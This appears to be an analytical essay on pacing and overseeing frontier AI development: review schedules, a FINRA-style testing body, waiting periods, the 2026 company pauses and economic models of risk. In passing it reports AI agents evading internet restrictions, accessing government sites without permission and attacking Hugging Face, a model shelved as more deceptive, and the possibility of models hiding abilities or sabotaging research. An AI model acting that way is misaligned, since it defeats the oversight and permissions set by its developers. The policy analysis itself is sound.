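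Even within two years, a developer releasing a flagship model every 56 days would release 13. A sunset clause can therefore keep the rules up to date, but regulators can't use it to decide when to examine a particular model.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Hassabis proposes a body that would update its own rules much more often than a legislature can. He models it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for American stockbrokers. AI companies would provide most of its funding, and independent technical experts would sit on its board.

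The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. The body would update its tests about every three months and retire those that had become too easy. It would initially develop the tests with developers, but would later create secret ones so that they couldn't train their models to pass.

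Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work before the end of the year (Axios, 2026: *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and others in the industry endorsed the idea. Within a week, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator along these lines, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

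The quarterly updates are a sensible use of a fixed schedule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together release about five flagship models in three months, so some would be given tests that were already becoming too easy. But the body could prepare new tests at any time without making a developer wait. An elected legislature couldn't vote on benchmarks every three months, and it would have no particular skill in choosing them.

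Under this plan, the standards body decides whether a model is capable enough to need a review. That is better than leaving the decision to each developer, but a developer could still train a model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks, or improve only abilities that the benchmarks don't cover. Hassabis thinks companies will want the prestige of being called a frontier lab, which may be true of Google and its main competitors. Prestige is less likely to persuade a company whose model is just above a threshold and whose release a review would delay by a month.

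Updating the thresholds could also exempt dangerous models. Hassabis wants to update the thresholds as AI improves, and would exempt every model below them. If the body raised them to keep pace with the best models, an ability that required a review in 2026 might not require one in 2028, though it would be no less dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that today's cyber capabilities could be in open-source models within 18 months, and nobody can recall those models once they are released. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability and adding new thresholds above it.

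The Council on Foreign Relations article also compares companies that pay for their own assessment to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but critics worry that those members' interests can shift towards the industry's. The article therefore recommends that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only neutral, non-industry money fund decisions about what counts as "safe" and "tested". It also warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be a major target for spies.

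A body based in the United States would also struggle to cover the whole field. Hassabis wants the same standards for models from every country, but TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* points out that he doesn't explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit theirs. The body could keep a paid service off the US market, but Americans could still download a Chinese model's weights.

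Amodei would give the government more power from the start than Hassabis would. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Amodei's plan for a federal agency that could immediately block a release with Hassabis's plan, which would begin as voluntary. The two are closer on who does the testing, because Amodei would let private organisations do it under government inspection. Amodei's proposal depends on a computing threshold, so it is more likely to miss a small model with dangerous abilities. Hassabis's depends on benchmark scores, so it is more likely to miss a large model that hides its abilities.

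### Dates in the White House accord

In September 2026, the Trump administration and several AI companies signed a weaker agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, have internal teams check the monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and let an independent board committee review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

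CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim for the board committee to meet by that date.

Fixed dates work well for tasks like these. Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December, and the answer doesn't depend on which model it is selling. But a company could meet every date by hiring an auditor with few staff and a narrow assignment. The dates also don't determine when the auditor examines a model.

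### What belongs on a calendar

A fixed schedule suits work that should start without anyone having to justify it, such as auditing companies. An auditor who comes every year doesn't need to suspect a company first, and the company can't keep the auditor away by reporting that nothing has changed. A fixed schedule suits examining models less well, because most releases are small steps and an occasional one is a large jump.

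| Task | When to start it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a company follows its own procedures | Every year | Procedures change slowly, and a year provides several releases to sample |
| Replace old tests | Every three months or so | Tests wear out even if no single release is dramatic |
| Reconsider thresholds in law | Every two years or so | Legislators may otherwise leave an outdated number in force |
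| Examine a model in full | After a large gain since the last full examination | Reviewers have more time for the models that have changed most |
| Re-examine safeguards | When a model gets new tools, wider permissions or more users | The danger can grow without a new model |
| Investigate an incident | As soon as someone detects it | Evidence disappears and the fault may still be there |

A trigger can also shorten the queue. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a developer that releases a model every 56 days gains about 2.1 points with each release. If a regulator did a full review only when a model scored at least 5 points above the last one it had fully reviewed, it would usually fully review every third release. The five developers in the earlier example would then need about 11 full reviews a year instead of 33. An agency with two teams would have enough time left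 to spend more than two weeks on each of the other 22 models.

This calculation assumes that progress is steady and that a general score is a good guide to danger. Because a jump in one skill may not show up in such a score, the regulator would also need separate triggers for abilities such as hacking and biology, which would increase the number of full reviews.

A trigger also needs a time limit. If nothing sets it off for six months, either the developer's models have hardly changed or the trigger has missed a change. The regulator can't tell which without looking, so it should then examine the developer's most capable model, even if only staff can use it.

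## Should AI development be slowed so that oversight can keep up?

A limited slowdown would probably be worthwhile once AI models do much of the work of building their successors, as long as people use the extra time well. It would help testers and auditors far more than legislators. The typical gap between one developer's flagship models would have to grow from 56 days to 84 for a 12-week review to keep pace, and more than sixfold for an annual audit. No waiting period comes close to the five years that the EU took to propose, pass and start enforcing its AI Act. Companies' voluntary slowdowns in 2026 mostly lasted weeks, and there is little sign that their competitors joined in.

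### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to a headline in The AI Daily Brief.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, spent most of the following week working out how the United States could do this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options:

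- Companies would temporarily stop improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Companies would use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
- Companies could use an AI model in AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
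- Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month.

The group thinks the risk limit would be the best rule if assessors could apply it competently, but also the hardest to run. Its example limit of 1% a month is very loose. If three companies each stayed exactly at that limit for a year, the combined chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99^36, or about 30%. The group accepts that this is enormous by aviation standards, but its example assumes that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk.

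In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November as a follow-up to his September essay, Amodei (2026) proposed a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams describes the last part as safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models. Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

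Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they want to limit how much smarter than people AI can become, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve. The essay is less detailed than Amodei's and gives government no role, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report.

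Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which they unveiled on 23 September, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules and a review process. People who break the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill, though it was unlikely to pass Congress.

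The bill's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. The sponsors' summary defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, limits it to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A prosecutor could arguably apply the summary's broader wording to models already on sale.

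### What a waiting period would do

A waiting period is a required delay between finishing a model and putting it to a given use. Amodei wants one to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. He says today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. In Rosa's terms, a waiting period would reduce the desynchronisation between AI development and oversight by slowing development.

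Anthropic has adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic could use the new model to look for flaws in its monitoring from the first day. It can also keep using older models for capability research during the 14 days. Because the rule is voluntary, Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Constantin reports that Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the period might get longer.

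Amodei wants Congress to set the period at 60 to 90 days for the whole industry and let a qualified agency extend it. The power to extend may matter more than the extra weeks, because it would let an outside body keep a worrying model out of research. Under Anthropic's own rule, only Anthropic can do that after day 14. But if the agency made no decision, the model would presumably start work when the period ended, so an understaffed agency would have the same problem as one that misses a review deadline.

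The table compares these periods with checks that evaluators have made or planned.

| Check | Time needed | Fits in 14 days? | Fits in 60? | Fits in 90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days | Just | Yes | Yes |
| Transluce's planned review of OpenAI's tests | Six weeks | No | Yes | Yes |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed, including the report | 85 days | No | No | Just |
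| A six-month audit at assurance level 2 | About 183 days | No | No | No |
| Hong and colleagues' biology trial, including publication | About eight months | No | No | No |

Fourteen days is therefore enough for one round of tests, if the testers have access on the day training ends and nothing goes wrong. Sixty days would also give the developer time to fix a problem and the testers time to check the fix. In the earlier invented example, the chance of missing a hidden danger is 49% after 14 days of testing, 5% after 60 and 1% after 90.

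A waiting period also limits how quickly improvements can build on one another. If each model has to wait before it helps build the next, there can be at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. Developers already release about six or seven flagships a year, so even a 60-day wait would mainly prevent future acceleration and would not slow today's pace much. It would also not limit how much better each generation could be.

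The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule is stricter, and the public would usually get a model before the developer used it for AI research. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview 105 days before the first general release. A 90-day wait would have ended 15 days before that release, and a nine-month wait more than five months after it. The nine-month rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or pass its own goals to its successor.

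### The slowdowns of 2026

The table's details of OpenAI's August pause come from EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, and 凤凰网 describes the incidents behind the company's September pause. The reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra come from Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* covers Anthropic's delay.

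| What the company did | Length | Trigger | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release | Two weeks, but its largest planned run stayed on hold after that | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that GPT-6 Astra could reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| September: OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear | An agent got round internet restrictions to use a public chatbot; agents had accessed government sites without permission | GPT-6.1 Astra was outside the pause |
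| September: OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for this version | In internal tests it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more often acted without permission | OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base model |
| November: Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No incident, according to Anthropic; it wanted to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November |

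OpenAI acted each time because it had already found a problem. During the August pause, it tightened security in its research systems, tested its defences by attacking them and expanded its monitoring. It released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after announcing the pause. In September, an agent still found a gap in its internet restrictions. The gap may have been unrelated to the August work, but two weeks is a short time to look for unknown faults.

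Anthropic's delay is more unusual because the company says no incident caused it. It moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, followed by more than 100 others. The company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues, but that number means little without knowing how serious they were. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

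In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because US companies are so close together. Six weeks is a long time in a race between minor versions, but only about 11% of the 383 days that typically separate whole-number generations. Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic had planned to start training in November. The company had listed its shares 11 days before Amodei's essay, so it had a reason to look careful, although a delay could also reduce its sales.

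### Did competitors slow down?

Google doesn't appear to have slowed. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed the leap in Gemini's abilities to self-improvement. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* drew a similar contrast between OpenAI and Meta.

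OpenAI released no new flagship between 3 September and the end of November, a gap of 88 days compared with its usual 56. The two September decisions probably contributed to the delay. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate by holding back its own top models until the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about six weeks later, after Google had released Gemini 4 Argon.

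Company leaders have said they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes statements by Hassabis in January and Amodei in February that make roughly this offer. If everyone makes the same offer, nobody has to go first. OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. This is a good reason to prefer a law, which would apply to every company on the same day.

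Earlier promises were also conditional. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, but says none had taken meaningful steps to honour this. That is harsh on OpenAI, whose two-week pause in August was roughly what it had promised, although OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards had caught up.

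### How much delay does safety need?

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who wants to promise that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling, and that no level of capability will arrive more than a fixed number of months late, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. The regulator doesn't know how much protection a month of safety research provides.

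The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. A developer divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later model. The rate of catastrophe per month is:

λ = (h + kv) × e^(−S)

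Here h is the danger from using the current model, v is how fast capability is rising, and k is the danger from each unit of capability gained. Both h and k vary with the model's capability. Adding 0.69 to S halves the risk.

In this model, slowing development makes each month safer, but reaching the same capability takes more months. The total danger from capability gains is the same at any speed, while the danger from using AI grows with time. A slowdown that produced no safety knowledge would therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

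The main result takes three steps:

1. The final model has to stay under the ceiling c. Even if capability has stopped rising, its risk is h × e^(−S), so the developer needs S to be at least ln(h / c).
2. Knowledge can't grow faster than a × g per month. Here g is the fastest growth in the paper's base case, with all computing power on safety, and a is the true productivity of safety research compared with that case.
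3. Dividing the knowledge needed by the fastest growth gives the shortest possible development time, T:

T ≥ ln(h / c) / (a × g)

In Gan's worked example, the final model would have a risk rate of 2.82 a month without any protection, about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492. At the base-case productivity of safety research, developing enough protection to meet the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, so there are 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the base case (17.2 / 30), the regulator can't meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline under any rule.

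Gan then describes a policy that can keep both. For 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of the total instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the base case. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the base case at full speed. But customers would get no service for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

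These percentages illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. The 75% and the 12-month deadline come from the AI Futures Project's example, while Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers put the risk at 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. The model also assumes that the developer obeys the rule, and that a year of research on weaker models still protects people from much stronger ones. If that research goes out of date quickly, an early delay would help much less.

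Legislators can set the length of a delay or the level of risk that remains after it, but they can promise both only if they know something about the science. Amodei's waiting period sets a minimum delay but not the remaining risk, unless the agency uses its power to extend the wait.

### Waiting to learn about harms

The regulator in Gan's model knows how dangerous the technology is and needs time to make it safer. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) studied a different problem, in which society doesn't yet know how harmful a new technology will be but learns more over time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, summarises their result as gradual adoption.

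Suppose there is a 10% chance that a technology will turn out to be very harmful, and that people will find out within two years. If everyone adopts it now and they can't undo the harm, the discovery comes too late. If only a few hospitals and banks adopt it at first, society loses some benefits for two years but can still stop. This delay is useful even if nobody does any safety research. The delay is in adoption, so a developer could keep building new models while customers adopted them slowly.

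But people often discover a technology's faults by using it. OpenAI learned that its agents would attack Hugging Face because it was running them in a safety test. It might never have learned this by waiting longer without running them.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that decides how fast to scale up a technology it can't scale back down. The model combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may care too little about harm to others or gain too much if things go well. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, in which the regulator caps how far the technology can scale in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives.

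The speed limit works because a company that stays below it probably has private evidence of danger or wants to wait for more evidence. Either way, the regulator can let the company go slower without knowing what it has learned. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later. A tax could give the company the wrong reasons to stop early.

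The theorem supports a speed limit in general but doesn't specify how strict it should be, which is what people mostly disagree about. It also assumes that the regulator adjusts the limit sensibly. A fixed wait of 60 days for every model would not change with the evidence, so Amodei's proposal is adaptive only because the agency can extend the wait.

### Would China take the lead?

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. If so, slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, and the US government could let its companies speed up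 again if their lead became too small.

These are rough estimates by people who want a slowdown, and the plan to speed up again would work only if the government noticed in time. The argument about theft is stronger. The AI Futures Project says US companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so a race could give China the same abilities almost immediately. Time spent on security might therefore increase the American lead. Amodei also supports tighter controls on exports of AI chips, which would slow China directly.

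A waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much easier to defend against this objection than a pause with no end date. It would affect only the newest model's role in research, and all other work would continue. Losses could still add up over several model generations if Chinese developers observed no such limit.

### Lost benefits

A slowdown would delay any benefits from the next models. Amodei and OpenAI expect large gains in medicine and science, and some patients who are ill now won't live long enough to receive a treatment that arrives two years late.

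The drawbacks of a slowdown depend heavily on what is slowed. Current models can stay on sale while development slows, and under the AI Futures Project's 70% rule customers might get more computing power than before. Gan's second paper suggests that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on could also reduce some of the risk without delaying any new capability. In its main example, customers lose 11.5% of their services during the period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The remaining danger would still be great, but this option weakens the case for a slowdown as the only remedy.

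The benefits of slowing are uncertain too. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this would speed up gains in AI's capabilities. A speed limit on AI-assisted research suits this uncertainty fairly well, because it has little downside if such research turns out not to speed up those gains much.

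### Protection for incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says Amodei's rules would let large companies that can afford many lawyers shape regulation and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei spends pages on keeping AI under control and none on the officials who could block it, Freedom Bunker reports.

A waiting period protects leading companies less than a licence would. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, so most start-ups would never face it, and it gives companies just behind the leaders time to catch up. Risk assessments and outside testing require staff and paperwork, so they are more likely to favour large companies.

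Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay, but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have overridden some state laws and made dangerous models harder to block. In the essay, Amodei calls for almost the opposite, a federal law that sets a minimum states can exceed. Legislators can test Amodei's sincerity by introducing such a bill and seeing whether Anthropic lobbies for it.

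The AI Futures Project shares some of the concern about officials, because a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A rule about computing power or a waiting period, by contrast, applies to all companies equally.

### Can anyone check compliance?

An evaluator with access to a company's records could check compliance with a waiting period by looking at which models were used on which projects. Deciding whether a project was safety research would be harder, because work that helps people understand a model's reasoning, for example, may also help them make it more capable.

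Under its 25% rule, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results of their safety research. A company would then gain little by disguising capability research as safety research, because its competitors would get the results for free. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start the share at about 5% and increase it if the rule seemed to work.

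A pause has loopholes too. A company could generate training data beforehand and use it afterwards, or ask a customer to produce the data.

OpenAI's proposed thresholds would be especially hard to verify. The company wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies' figures are difficult to compare and don't capture some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its own figures from internal code that outsiders can't see.

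Evaluators inside American companies could probably solve enough of these problems to make a domestic rule workable. An agreement with China would also need ways to monitor data centres and detect hidden ones, since neither government would trust the other's auditors.

### Delay without a plan

Critics of a slowdown can fairly ask how the time would be used. Gan estimates that a 12-month pause in which all computing power served customers would cut later risks by about 40%, because developers would still learn something from studying models in use. If the computing power freed from capability research went to safety research, the cut would be about 89%. The exact percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, but a pause clearly reduces risk much more if the developer has safety research ready to start.

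A waiting period should therefore come with a list of tests that have to finish before the model is put to use, and someone should have the power to extend the wait if the tests aren't done. Legislators would also have to use the time, for example by funding government testing teams and choosing a regulator. If Congress spent those months arguing over which committee was in charge, oversight would not improve.

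### Critics who think slowing is too little

Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI considers a waiting period of 60 to 90 days too short. He said nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. He may underrate the proposed power to block unsafe models, but he is right about the waiting period, which wouldn't stop each generation of models from being a bigger advance than the last.

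Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can approve models safely one at a time, because scientists have no reliable way to tell how dangerous a model might become. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. Their objection also applies to the risk limit that their own organisation in August called its best guess at the ideal rule. thezvi has a similar worry about the parts of Amodei's plan that rely on companies' own risk reports, since a company could write a report that satisfied the law without taking it seriously.

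Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances until developers can make them safely, while keeping current AI applications available. The United States and China would lead the agreement, restrict large training runs and dangerous research, and check each other's compliance. The proposal addresses both competition with China and the risk of approving a dangerous model by mistake, but it depends on cooperation and monitoring that don't yet exist.

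A halt doesn't avoid the measurement problem either. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, officials would have to decide whether a model was superintelligent before a company finished building it, and whether development was safe enough to resume. If they can't judge this reliably, their mistakes under a ban would usually lead to lost benefits rather than a catastrophe. How much that advantage matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is. People who put the chance at 75% will accept a very long halt, while at 5% a wait of two or three months for each new model is easier to justify than a ban.
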